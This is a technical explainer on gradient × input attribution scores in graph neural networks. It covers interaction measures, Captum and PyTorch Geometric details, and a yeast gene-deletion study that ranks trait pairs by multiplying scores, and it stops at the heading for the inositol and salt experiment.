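# Reading pairwise interactions off a graph model with gradient × input scores, and how far such scores can be trusted

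## Graph models, attribution scores and what counts as an interaction

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Some researchers also multiply the scores of two inputs, treating a large product as a sign that the pair may act together.

Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, trained a neural network to predict how well the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* grows after two of its genes are deleted. Its input is what public databases record about those genes: the processes they take part in, the chemicals they are linked to, and their observable traits (phenotypes), such as heat sensitivity. A growth figure alone gives a biologist little to follow up, but a pair of traits, one from each gene, that contributed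 jointly to the prediction could be tested in the lab. To find such pairs, Kronström and colleagues scored the traits of each gene and multiplied the scores across the two genes.

### Computing on a graph

The database records form a knowledge graph, which *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines broadly as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Each edge is a statement with a subject, a predicate and an object. For example, one edge might be "gene G, has phenotype, decreased salt resistance", and another might link that phenotype to salt, the chemical it concerns.

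A graph neural network uses rounds of message passing to compute a vector, a list of numbers, for each node in a graph like this. *GraphNNK* (2026) splits each round into two steps. The network first aggregates the vectors of a node's neighbours, for instance by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and then uses the result to update the node's own vector.

Suppose the three nodes above form a chain, salt – phenotype – gene, and each has a single number instead of a vector. Salt starts at 4, the phenotype at 2 and the gene at 1. In each round, all nodes update at once, each adding the mean of its neighbours' numbers to its own.

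| | Salt | Phenotype | Gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| After one round | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| After two rounds | 10.5 | 9 | 7.5 |

After one round, the gene's 3 is its own 1 plus the phenotype's 2, with nothing from salt. Salt reaches the gene only in the second round, through the phenotype. In general, as *From Message-Passing to Linearized Graph Sequence Models* (2026) notes, each layer carries information exactly one link further, so a model needs at least *r* rounds to use a node at distance *r*.

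Unlike the toy network, real networks apply learned weights and a non-linear function in every round, so the result is no longer a plain weighted sum of the starting values. The yeast model then combines the two genes' final vectors and feeds them to an ordinary neural network, which outputs the growth figure.

### Scores for single inputs

Suppose the output to explain is the gene's final number, 7.5. If we trace it back through the two rounds, it equals 1.5 times the gene's starting value, plus 2 times the phenotype's, plus 0.5 times salt's. These three multipliers are the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes gradients as measuring how infinitesimal changes in the inputs affect the prediction. The gradient is the same everywhere in the toy model, but in a trained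 network it changes from one input to the next and describes the network's behaviour only very close to the example being explained.

An attribution score is meant to measure how much of the output an input accounts for. Wang and colleagues define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with *d* features and returns *d* scores. They point out that with *d* unknown scores and only one prediction, there are infinitely many ways to divide up the prediction. Designers therefore impose extra conditions, commonly that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for some reference input. Gradient × input, the method used in the yeast study, multiplies each gradient by the value of its input and meets that condition only in special cases.

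The reference input, called the baseline, represents the absence of the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices as all zeros, the average of the data, an example from the training set, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. They show that the choice affects the scores, using the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1) and integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), the two inputs receive ½ each. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider both results valid, but for different comparisons.

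Ablation is the more direct approach. The experimenter removes an input, or sets it to its baseline, and runs the model again. Setting salt to 0 in the toy lowers the gene's final number from 7.5 to 5.5, a drop of 2. On a graph, the experimenter can also remove salt by cutting its link to the phenotype. The output then falls only to 6, a drop of 1.5, because the phenotype averages over its one remaining neighbour instead of over two neighbours, one of them set to zero. So even in a three-node model, the effect of removing salt depends on how it is removed. Wang and colleagues raise a further problem with larger models. Removal can itself damage the input, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change in output comes from losing an important feature and how much from the damage.

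Attribution scores are faithful if they match what the model computes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can persuade readers without reflecting the computation that produced the output. For example, a yeast ranking with salt stress and cell-membrane traits near the top would look sensible to a biologist whether or not the network had used them. In the toy example, anyone can check the scores against the three multipliers. A trained network has no known correct scores to check against, so researchers use indirect tests, many of them forms of ablation. Sarpong and Commey report that these tests often disagree about which method is more faithful.

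### Interaction as a departure from adding up

Everything so far concerns one input at a time. For a pair, start from the output with neither input present, *f*(neither). Adding the first input alone changes the output by *f*(first only) − *f*(neither), and adding the second alone changes it by *f*(second only) − *f*(neither). Adding both changes it by *f*(both) − *f*(neither). If the inputs do not interact, the last change is the sum of the other two. The interaction is whatever is left over when the separate effects are subtracted from the joint one:

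*f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither)

Here are three functions of two inputs *u* and *v*, all at *u* = *v* = 1, with 0 as the baseline for both.

| Function | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*u* + 2*v* | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *uv* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *u* or *v* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both inputs of 3*u* + 2*v* matter a good deal, but they do not interact. In *uv*, neither input has any effect when the other is zero, so the whole output is interaction. In the third function, either input alone is enough to produce the full output, so adding the second changes nothing and the interaction is negative.

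A feature can have a nonlinear effect without interacting with another feature. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives a small table in which a prediction falls from 100 to 90 to 70 as one feature rises from 1 to 2 to 3. The effect is nonlinear, but switching on a second feature adds 20 at every level, so the table has no interaction. Gao and Sun then change one cell so that the second feature adds 60 at level 3 and still adds 20 elsewhere, which raises the four-term difference between levels 1 and 3 from 0 to 40. Under their general definition, which covers whole tables of values, two features interact when no sum of one function of the first feature and one function of the second can reproduce the table.

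*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) applies the four-term difference to one prediction at a time. It holds the other features at their observed values, replaces the pair with values from other rows of the data, and averages the result over many such rows. If the model has no term coupling the two features, the difference is zero for every row.

The interaction value still depends on the baseline. With *u* = 1, *v* = 0 as the baseline, the interaction in *uv* at (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0, because *u* never changes. The value also does not identify the mechanism. Oh observes that an "or" with both inputs on and an "and" with one input off can have the same interaction value. For example, "*u* and *v*" at *u* = 1, *v* = 0, against the baseline *u* = 0, *v* = 1, gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for "or" in the table. The inputs substitute for each other in the "or",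 whereas in the "and" the absence of *v* stops *u* from having an effect.

### Interactions in the model and in the cell

All of this describes the model's function, which anyone who can run the model can compute. The cell may behave differently. Gao and Sun remark that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data contain none, because the model also fits noise. They trained two models of the same kind on separate parts of a French motor-insurance dataset. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for the first model's strongest pair, vehicle age and vehicle brand, but only 3% of the pattern for its fifth-strongest, vehicle age and region. Replication of this kind weeds out noise, but an interaction that replicates may still not be real, because Gao and Sun allow that every model trained by a given algorithm may assign an interaction to the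 wrong one of two correlated pairs.

Geneticists usually expect the effects of two unrelated mutations to multiply rather than add. They measure fitness as growth relative to a normal strain and expect the fitness of a double mutant to be the product of the two single-mutant fitnesses. The paper on *TheCellMap.org*, a database of yeast genetic interactions, measures an interaction as the deviation from that product. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, checked the rule against large yeast screens. For pairs in which the fitter of the two single mutants had a fitness of 72%, the median error was −0.8% under the product rule and 9.8% under an additive rule. Errors for individual pairs varied widely around the median.

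The two conventions can give different results for the same cells, so a claim that two genes interact needs to specify the scale. Suppose one deletion reduces fitness to 0.8 and another to 0.5. The product rule predicts 0.4 for the double mutant, so a strain with a fitness of exactly 0.4 shows no genetic interaction. The four-term difference for the same strain, counting each deletion as an input, is 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.1. On logarithms of fitness the difference is zero, because logarithms turn products into sums. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects*, a 2013 paper, uses this conversion to write the geneticists' rule in additive form. A network that had learned exactly the product rule would still show a positive interaction between any two harmful deletions on its raw growth output.

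The model corresponds even less closely to the cell for traits. A geneticist can delete a gene, but no laboratory procedure corresponds to ablating a trait in the model, which means deleting a database entry or blanking its numbers. Sarpong and Commey warn that applied papers have treated attribution scores as descriptions of the underlying phenomenon, which is not justified without a separate causal argument. An interaction between two traits in the network is at most a reason to design an experiment, and the experiment will have to vary something else, such as what is in the growth medium.

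### Three views of the practice

Researchers who multiply two inputs' scores use the product to generate hypotheses about interactions with little computation. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, and one set of single-input scores is enough to rank them all. Researchers then use laboratory experiments to determine which of the top-ranked pairs really interact.

Others hold that an interaction must be measured as a departure from additivity, by changing each input alone and both together. Oh similarly argues that a single score per feature cannot show whether the feature acts alone or only in combination.

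A more sceptical view is that gradient scores are too unreliable to build on, however they are processed afterwards. This view rests on failures like those Sarpong and Commey catalogue. For example, an input can matter a great deal but have a gradient near zero, and a tiny change to an input can alter the scores substantially while barely changing the prediction.

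## Gradient times input: definition, justification and use in Captum

Take a model *f* and an example with feature values *x*₁ to *xₙ*. Gradient × input gives feature *i* the score

score*ᵢ* = *xᵢ* · ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

where ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* is the gradient for that feature, computed at the example itself. The score can be positive or negative, and it has the same units as the output.

### An estimate of what zeroing an input would do

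The usual justification is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function near a point with its tangent there. Along the tangent, changing feature *i* by an amount *d* changes the output by *d* · ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*. Setting the feature to zero is a change of *d* = −*xᵢ*, so

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *xᵢ* = 0) ≈ *xᵢ* · ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

The left side is the result of an ablation with a baseline of zero, and the right side is the score. The approximation uses the slope at *xᵢ* for the whole interval from *xᵢ* to 0, so it works well if the slope barely changes over that interval.

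Gradient × input is attractive because it is fast. Ablating *n* features one at a time takes *n* further runs of the model, whereas a single backward pass, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output to the inputs, yields all *n* scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) notes that ablation-style methods can take hours for a single image.

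For a linear model, such as the salt–phenotype–gene chain, the slope never changes, so the estimate is exact. Salt has the value 4 and the gradient 0.5, so its score is 2, which is also how far the output fell when salt was set to 0. The phenotype scores 4 and the gene 1.5, and the three scores add up to the output of 7.5.

Gradient × input scores also add up to the output for some networks that are not linear. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given example, each ReLU is either on or off. Until one of them switches, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the gradients as weights, plus a constant that comes from any biases (constants added inside the units). If the network has no biases, that constant is zero and the scores add up to the output exactly.

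Here is a small network of this kind with two ReLUs:

*f* = 2 · ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

At *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, the units output 1 and 4, so *f* = 6. Both units are on, so the gradient is 2 + 1 = 3 for *x*₁ and −4 + 1 = −3 for *x*₂. The scores are therefore 9 and −3. They sum to 6, but scores that sum to the output can still misstate the effect of setting a single input to 0. Setting *x*₂ to 0 raises the output by 3, to 9, which matches its score of −3. Setting *x*₁ to 0 lowers the output by 5, to 1, rather than by 9, because the first unit switches off once *x*₁ falls below 2.

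When a network multiplies values that depend on its inputs, the gradient × input scores may no longer sum to the output. For *f* = *uv*, each input scores *uv*, which is exactly how much the output falls when that input is set to zero, but the two scores sum to twice the output. This matters for the yeast model because Kronström and colleagues multiply the two genes' vectors element by element. In a version of that model built only from bias-free ReLU layers and this multiplication, scaling every input by *k* would scale the output by *k*², and the scores would sum to twice the predicted growth.

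### From saliency maps to DeepLIFT

The method grew out of image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the gradient alone. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance, so they used a Taylor expansion to treat a deep network as linear around one image. They took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest value across each pixel's three channels. The resulting "saliency map" marks the pixels where a small change would affect the class score most.

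An input's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that input, which is different from how much the input contributed. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of total capital after ten years, *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an investor should put the next dollar into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient × input attributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second. (The paper prints the second contribution as 1,000, which does not fit its total.) Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one.

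In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) used gradient × input as a baseline for their own method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the real input and a reference input, then divides up the difference in output according to how much each unit's activation changed. They found that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved saliency maps for images. Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of the added sharpness comes from the image itself.

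Shrikumar and colleagues also tested a task designed around an interaction between two features. The inputs were DNA sequences 200 letters long. Positive sequences contained both the patterns GATA and CAGATG, and negative sequences contained only one of them. In the example they show, DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns, while gradient × input found CAGATG but missed GATA.

The same paper showed that gradient × input is equivalent to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output and works back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. In the two-unit network above, the output of 6 splits into 2 from the first unit and 4 from the second. The first unit received 3 from *x*₁ and −2 from *x*₂, a total of 1, so its share of 2 splits into 6 and −4. The second received 3 and 1, so its share of 4 splits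 into 3 and 1. The totals are 9 for *x*₁ and −3 for *x*₂, the same as gradient × input.

This happens because each unit's activation appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, and cancels. This leaves the input times the weights along every active path, which is the input times the gradient. The proof requires that units be piecewise linear, such as ReLUs, and that the bias count as one of each unit's inputs, so the bias receives its own share of the output.

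Ancona and colleagues extended the result by proving that the standard form of LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, which replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same, so LRP and gradient × input agree. For a sigmoid, whose output at zero is ½, the ratio grows without limit as the unit's input approaches zero, and LRP gave meaningless scores in their experiments. They also proved that LRP matches the basic form of DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and its units output zero for an input of zero. All three methods therefore give the same scores in a bias-free ReLU network.

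None of them agrees with ablation in general. Ancona and colleagues say that a method satisfies sensitivity-*n* if, for any *n* features, the scores add up to the drop in output when all *n* are removed together. They prove that the methods they studied satisfy it for every *n* only if the model behaves linearly. For example, if the scores matched the effect of removing each feature alone and each pair together, the joint effect of two features would always equal the sum of their separate effects, and there would be no interactions.

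### Integrated gradients

A single gradient can be zero for an input that matters. This saturation problem led Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to average gradients over a range of inputs. They regarded gradient × input as a reasonable starting point, because practitioners debug linear models by multiplying each coefficient by its feature value. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the example *x*:

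IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the example. The scores obey a sum rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σ IG*ᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

The rule follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output changes at the rate Σ(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, and integrating that rate along the line gives the total change.

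Adding a bias is enough to make the methods give different scores. The table gives the scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two-unit network, first as above and then with a bias of −0.5 inside the first unit.

| Network at (3, 1) | Output | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Drop when each is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 6 | 9 and −3 | 9 and −3 | 5 and −3 |
| Bias of −0.5 | 5 | 9 and −3 | 6 and −1 | 4 and −3 |

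The bias keeps the first unit off for the first half of the line, so integrated gradients counts only half of that unit's slope, and the scores sum to the new output of 5. Gradient × input uses only the slope at the end of the line. Its scores still sum to 6, which is 1 more than the output, because they leave out the bias's contribution of −1. Ancona and colleagues point out that ablation fits the same scheme, since the drop in output equals the input times its average gradient as that input alone moves from zero to its actual value. All three methods multiply an input by a gradient, but they measure the gradient at different points.

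For a linear model with weights *w*, the gradient is *w* at every point between the baseline *x*′ and the input *x*, so integrated gradients gives (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · *wᵢ*. With a zero baseline, this is gradient × input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mistakenly gives half that value, because a stray α in its integral turns *w* into *w*/2. With this factor of one half, the scores would sum to only half of the change in output, violating the sum rule. The paper's randomization experiments do not depend on the factor.

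Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, several of which gradient × input also satisfies. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, a feature that the function ignores scores zero, and the scores of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. Gradient × input fails completeness and the requirement that a feature get a nonzero score if it is the only difference from the baseline and the output changes. Integrated gradients satisfies all these axioms and also treats interchangeable features alike. It is the only method that does so among those that integrate gradients along a single path. Sarpong and Commey add that such uniqueness results fix the class of permitted methods in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

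### The Captum code

Kronström and colleagues computed their scores with Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for models written in PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) write in *Captum* that the library can be used with any PyTorch model, including models of graphs. Its class for gradient × input is InputXGradient.

A user creates the object with one argument, the function that runs the model, and then calls its attribute method with up to three:

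- the inputs to score, either as one array or as a tuple of several arrays, with one row per example;
- a target index, which selects the output to explain when the model has more than one;
- any additional arguments that the model needs but that should not receive scores.

Captum's *Input X Gradient* page gives the example of a classifier that takes 32 by 32 pixel colour images and outputs ten class probabilities. Setting the target to 4 selects class 4 and returns one score for each colour value of each pixel. A model that predicts a single growth figure needs no target.

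Captum's code first records whether the user supplied a tuple and, if not, wraps the single array in one so that later steps can treat both cases alike. It turns on gradient tracking for the inputs, runs the model, and computes the gradient of the target output with respect to each array. One line then multiplies each input by its gradient to produce the scores: `input * gradient for input, gradient in zip(inputs, gradients)`. The code then restores the original tracking settings and returns the scores in the same shape as the inputs.

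The documentation calls this "a baseline approach", meaning a simple method to compare others with. The wording is unfortunate because "baseline" can also mean a reference input, which InputXGradient does not let the user choose. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient × input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros.

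Other Captum classes offer more control. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page describes an option, multiply_by_inputs, which is on by default. Switching it off leaves out the factor (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) and returns the average gradient, a local attribution. The class uses a baseline of zero unless the user gives another, approximates the integral with 50 steps by default, and can report how far the scores are from satisfying the sum rule. LayerGradientXActivation, which multiplies gradients by the values inside a chosen layer, such as an embedding layer, has the same switch. InputXGradient always multiplies and has no built-in check of the sum, although a user can easily add up the scores and compare them with the output.

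### Scores for nodes and links

A graph model takes a set of node vectors and a list of links, and Captum has no special handling for either. PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph neural networks, applies Captum to graph models through a class called CaptumExplainer. In the library's current documentation, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer* lists six supported Captum methods, including InputXGradient, integrated gradients and plain saliency. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, the library's tutorial for version 2.7.0, warns that the interface may still change.

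The user can ask for scores on nodes, on links or on both. For nodes, PyTorch Geometric's *captum.py* passes the feature values to Captum unchanged and treats the whole graph as one example. The result is a table with one row per node and one column per feature. A graph with several node types, such as the yeast graph, has a separate table for each type.

Links have no value to multiply by, so the code gives every link a weight of 1, and the model multiplies each message by its link's weight. Because the weight is 1, gradient × input on a link equals the gradient with respect to that weight. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the message became zero.

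Silencing a message can affect the output differently from deleting the link. In the salt example, the link from salt to the phenotype scores 2, the same as salt itself. Deleting the link lowered the output by only 1.5, because a silenced message still counts in the phenotype's average and a deleted link does not. The two scores measure the same contribution, so adding node and link scores would count it twice.

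How a network aggregates messages also affects which nodes can receive a nonzero score. The yeast model takes the maximum over neighbours separately in each dimension. The gradient through a maximum goes only to the neighbour with the largest value, so a trait whose value is a close second in every dimension receives no gradient through this step.

Node vectors in such models are often learned embeddings, lists of numbers that have no individual meaning. CaptumExplainer returns a score for each number, and the user has to combine them into one score for the node. The Taylor argument favours a signed sum. If a node's embedding is *e*, the sum over its dimensions is

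Σ*ⱼ eⱼ* · ∂*f*/∂*eⱼ*

and this is the first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the whole embedding became zero. Adding absolute values instead can change the order of the nodes. A node whose dimensions score 5 and −4 has a signed sum of 1 and an absolute sum of 9. Another, with scores of 2 and 1, has 3 either way. The second node ranks higher by the signed sum and lower by the absolute one.

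### What zero stands for

If a feature is 1 when a gene has some trait and 0 when it doesn't, its gradient × input score equals the gradient when the trait is present. The score is always zero when the trait is absent, even if the model relies on its absence. Zero has a less natural meaning for DNA, where four 0/1 features encode the letter at each position. Shrikumar and colleagues observed in 2016 that gradient × input is then the gradient for the letter that is present. Setting that feature to zero leaves a position with no letter, which no real sequence has.

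In a learned embedding, a vector of zeros does not necessarily mean "absent". Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as a baseline for text models, but it can be an arbitrary choice, as it is in the yeast model. Kronström and colleagues represent each node as a box, a rectangular region with one side per dimension. Half of a node's numbers give the position of the box's lower corner, and the other half set its side lengths through the softplus function, ln(1 + *e*ˣ), which keeps them positive. A vector of zeros therefore describes a box with its lower corner at the origin and sides of ln 2, or about 0.69. A gradient × input score on these numbers estimates the effect of replacing a trait's box with that one, not of removing the trait from the graph.

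### Choices that change the ranking

Signs also matter when a user adds up scores over many examples. A trait that raises predicted growth by 4 for one pair of genes and lowers it by 4 for another has a signed total of 0 and an absolute total of 8. The signed total is useful for seeing which way a trait usually pushes the prediction, and the absolute total for seeing how much the trait matters. Within one example, an input with a score of −10 comes last in a signed ranking but may come first in a ranking by absolute value.

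In classifiers, the choice of output matters too. Most end with a softmax, which turns raw class scores into probabilities. Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and one input adds 5 to both raw scores while another adds 2 to A's alone. If we explain A's raw score, the first input gets 5 and the second gets 2. If we explain A's probability, the first input gets zero, because raising both scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores because a class's probability can rise only because other classes' scores fall. Shrikumar and colleagues also used raw scores in 2016, but first subtracted the average weight across classes, so an input that favours no class gets zero.

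When a two-class model outputs a single probability *p*, its final sigmoid multiplies every gradient by *p*(1 − *p*). This doesn't change the order of scores within an example, but it changes how much each example contributes to a total. The factor is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so the uncertain prediction gets roughly 25 times the weight of the confident one. If the user multiplies two scores before summing over examples, the factor is squared and the ratio exceeds 600. PyTorch Geometric requires probabilities for two-class models, so its users get this weighting by default. The yeast model predicts a growth figure directly, so it doesn't have this weighting.

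## The case for multiplying scores: the yeast gene-deletion study

Kronström and colleagues trained a model on data from public databases, multiplied its attribution scores, and followed up with an experiment on living yeast.

### Ten million double deletions

The growth measurements come from a 2016 screen in which Michael Costanzo and colleagues deleted pairs of yeast genes and compared each double mutant's growth with that of cells without deletions. Kronström and colleagues used the fitness values for the 10,085,183 gene pairs tested under one standard condition, at 30°C. Because all the strains grew in the same condition, these values do not show how any strain responds to added salt or a particular nutrient.

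The model gets its information about salt and nutrients from the knowledge graph. Most of the graph comes from the Saccharomyces Genome Database, a curated record of what biologists have observed about each yeast gene. A second database, BioCyc, supplies chemical reactions and pathways. The nodes fall into eight groups, including genes, phenotypes, chemicals and biological processes. Kronström and colleagues added a reverse link for every link, so that information could flow in both directions, and dropped link types that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, which left 72 link types. They also removed the database's records of genetic interactions, because many came from the same kind of screen and would have given the model the answers.

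When a phenotype concerns a chemical, the graph stores it twice. For example, the gene YBL030C has the phenotype "decreased utilisation of carbon source" for lactate. One path runs from the gene through a phenotype node to lactate, and a separate link of type "decreased nutrient utilisation" runs directly from the gene to lactate. Kronström and colleagues added these direct links because they improved prediction. The links also affect the attribution scores, since the network can use the same observation through either route and the score may be split between them.

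### The prediction model

Each node starts with a box embedding learned from the class hierarchies in the databases. The network then applies two layers of GraphSAGE, a form of message passing that joins a node's vector to a summary of its neighbours' vectors and applies learned weights to the result. Each combination of source type, link type and target type has its own weights. The summary within each combination is a maximum over the neighbours, which limits where gradients can flow. The network then averages the results across combinations.

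The model computes a vector of 128 numbers for each gene. It multiplies the vectors of the two deleted genes element by element and passes the products to a network with 64 hidden units and a single output, the predicted fitness.

To test the model, Kronström and colleagues split the genes, not the gene pairs, into ten groups. In each of ten rounds, they trained on pairs with both genes in nine of the groups, tested on pairs with both genes in the tenth, and discarded the mixed pairs. With an even split, about 81% of all pairs are available for training in each round, 1% are used for testing, and 18% are unused. The test is demanding because the model has seen no growth data for either gene in a test pair.

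The table gives the mean R², the share of the variation in fitness that the predictions account for.

| Model | Mean R² |
|---|---|
| Decision trees using 2,680 phenotype features | 0.211 |
| Graph network without class hierarchies | 0.348 |
| Graph network starting from box embeddings | 0.360 |
| The same, also trained to keep subclass boxes inside their superclass boxes | 0.377 |
| The 0.377 model with the gene vectors concatenated instead of multiplied | 0.349 |

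The graph evidently contains information about growth that a plain list of phenotypes lacks. Multiplying the gene vectors also worked better than concatenating them (placing them end to end). This may be because a product is the same whichever gene comes first, whereas a network given concatenated vectors has to learn that the order is irrelevant. But this symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because a version that used the overlap of the two genes' boxes was also symmetric and reached only 0.347.

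These figures measure how well the model predicts fitness, not how well it predicts interactions. A model could learn each gene's separate effect, multiply the two effects and get a good R² without capturing any genetic interactions. Kronström and colleagues write that fitness depends heavily on the traits of the individual genes. They use this to explain why the model did slightly better on 15,095 triple deletions, with an R² of 0.415, since the genes in those triples had already appeared in training as parts of double deletions. The model also tends to overestimate the fitness of the sickest mutants, which is where the most harmful gene combinations would show up.

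The ranking of trait pairs probably comes from an earlier version of the model. *Ontology-based box embeddings and knowledge graphs for predicting phenotypic traits* (Kronström, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the laboratory experiment, and Kronström and colleagues' cover letter for the extended paper describes the discovery example as taken from that original. Kronström's thesis, *Knowledge Representations for Scientific Discovery* (2025), summarises the earlier work and reports an R² of 0.360 for the earlier model.

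### From single scores to pairs

The ranking procedure, which Kronström and colleagues call Algorithm 1, has three steps:

1. For each double deletion, score the links that connect each deleted gene to its traits.
2. Multiply every score from the first gene by every score from the second.
3. Add each product to a running total for that pair of traits, and rank the pairs by their totals after the last deletion.

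The scores in this example are invented. In the first deletion, one gene has links for inositol use (0.3) and heat sensitivity (−0.1), and the other has links for salt resistance (0.2) and bleomycin resistance (0.4). In the second deletion, one gene has only a link for inositol use (0.1), and the other has only a link for salt resistance (0.5).

| Pair of traits | First deletion | Second deletion | Total |
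|---|---|---|---|
| Inositol use, bleomycin resistance | 0.12 | – | 0.12 |
| Inositol use, salt resistance | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Heat sensitivity, salt resistance | −0.02 | – | −0.02 |
| Heat sensitivity, bleomycin resistance | −0.04 | – | −0.04 |

The totals depend on how often two traits occur together as well as on the size of their scores. Inositol use and salt resistance have nearly the highest total from only two modest products, and a third would put them first. In a screen of ten million deletions, a pair of common traits has many more chances to build up a high total than a pair of rare ones.

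Kronström and colleagues note that the procedure works with any attribution method. Integrated gradients, for example, could supply the scores in the first step, but with Captum's default settings it would take roughly 50 times as much computation as gradient × input.

The paper leaves unclear whether nodes or links receive the scores. Its text assigns scores to the nodes connected to the deleted genes, but Algorithm 1 assigns them to links. The difference matters when both genes connect to the same node. For example, if both have a recorded salt phenotype, a score for the salt node combines its influence through the two genes, while each link score covers its influence through only one.

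A link has a single score, whereas a node has one for every number in its embedding (a chemical's box has ten dimensions and a phenotype's has five). The paper does not state how to combine a node's scores into the single score that Algorithm 1 needs, and the choice between a signed and an absolute sum can change the order of the pairs.

### The top of the list

Most pairs of traits in the graph do not correspond to an experiment that a yeast laboratory could easily run. Kronström and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which at least one trait concerns nutrients. A trait qualified if its phenotype belonged to one of six classes, such as nutrient uptake or the use of a nitrogen source, or if one of the direct nutrient-utilisation links connected the gene to a chemical. The other trait could be anything. These are the ten highest-ranked pairs after filtering:

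| Rank | First trait | Second trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inositol use | Bleomycin resistance | 0.003471 |
| 2 | Bleomycin resistance | Decreased use of glutamate as nitrogen source | 0.002002 |
| 3 | Inositol use | Sodium chloride resistance | 0.001985 |
| 4 | Decreased use of copper sulfate | Bleomycin resistance | 0.001705 |
| 5 | Cell morphology with sodium chloride | Decreased use of glutamate as nitrogen source | 0.001679 |
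| 6 | Inositol use | Fenpropimorph resistance | 0.001580 |
| 7 | Decreased use of a diphenyl phenanthroline | Resistance to the chemical CHEBI:49470 | 0.001541 |
| 8 | Bleomycin resistance | Decreased use of proline as nitrogen source | 0.001537 |
| 9 | Inositol use | Abnormal vacuoles with sodium chloride | 0.001500 |
| 10 | Decreased use of ethanol | Bleomycin resistance | 0.001477 |

Inositol is a vitamin-like compound that yeast uses in its cell membranes, bleomycin is a cancer drug that damages DNA, and fenpropimorph is a fungicide. Kronström and colleagues ruled out the first two pairs because bleomycin posed safety and practical problems in their laboratory. The highest-ranked pair they could test was therefore the third, inositol use and resistance to sodium chloride (table salt).

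Nine of the ten pairs involve inositol use, bleomycin or sodium chloride, but a few traits that score highly with every partner can't fully explain the list. If each trait had one fixed strength, inositol use would outscore decreased glutamate use by the same factor with any partner. With bleomycin resistance, that factor is 0.003471 / 0.002002, or about 1.73. Decreased glutamate use has a total of 0.001679 with salt-related cell morphology, so inositol use should reach about 0.0029 with the same partner and rank second. That pair would pass the filter, but it is not in the top ten.

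A trait's total therefore depends on which trait it is paired with. The scores may change with the other deleted gene, or some pairs of traits may occur together less often in the screen than others. Only the first explanation involves how the model treats the combination, and even then the total would not measure interaction.

### The inositol and salt experiment

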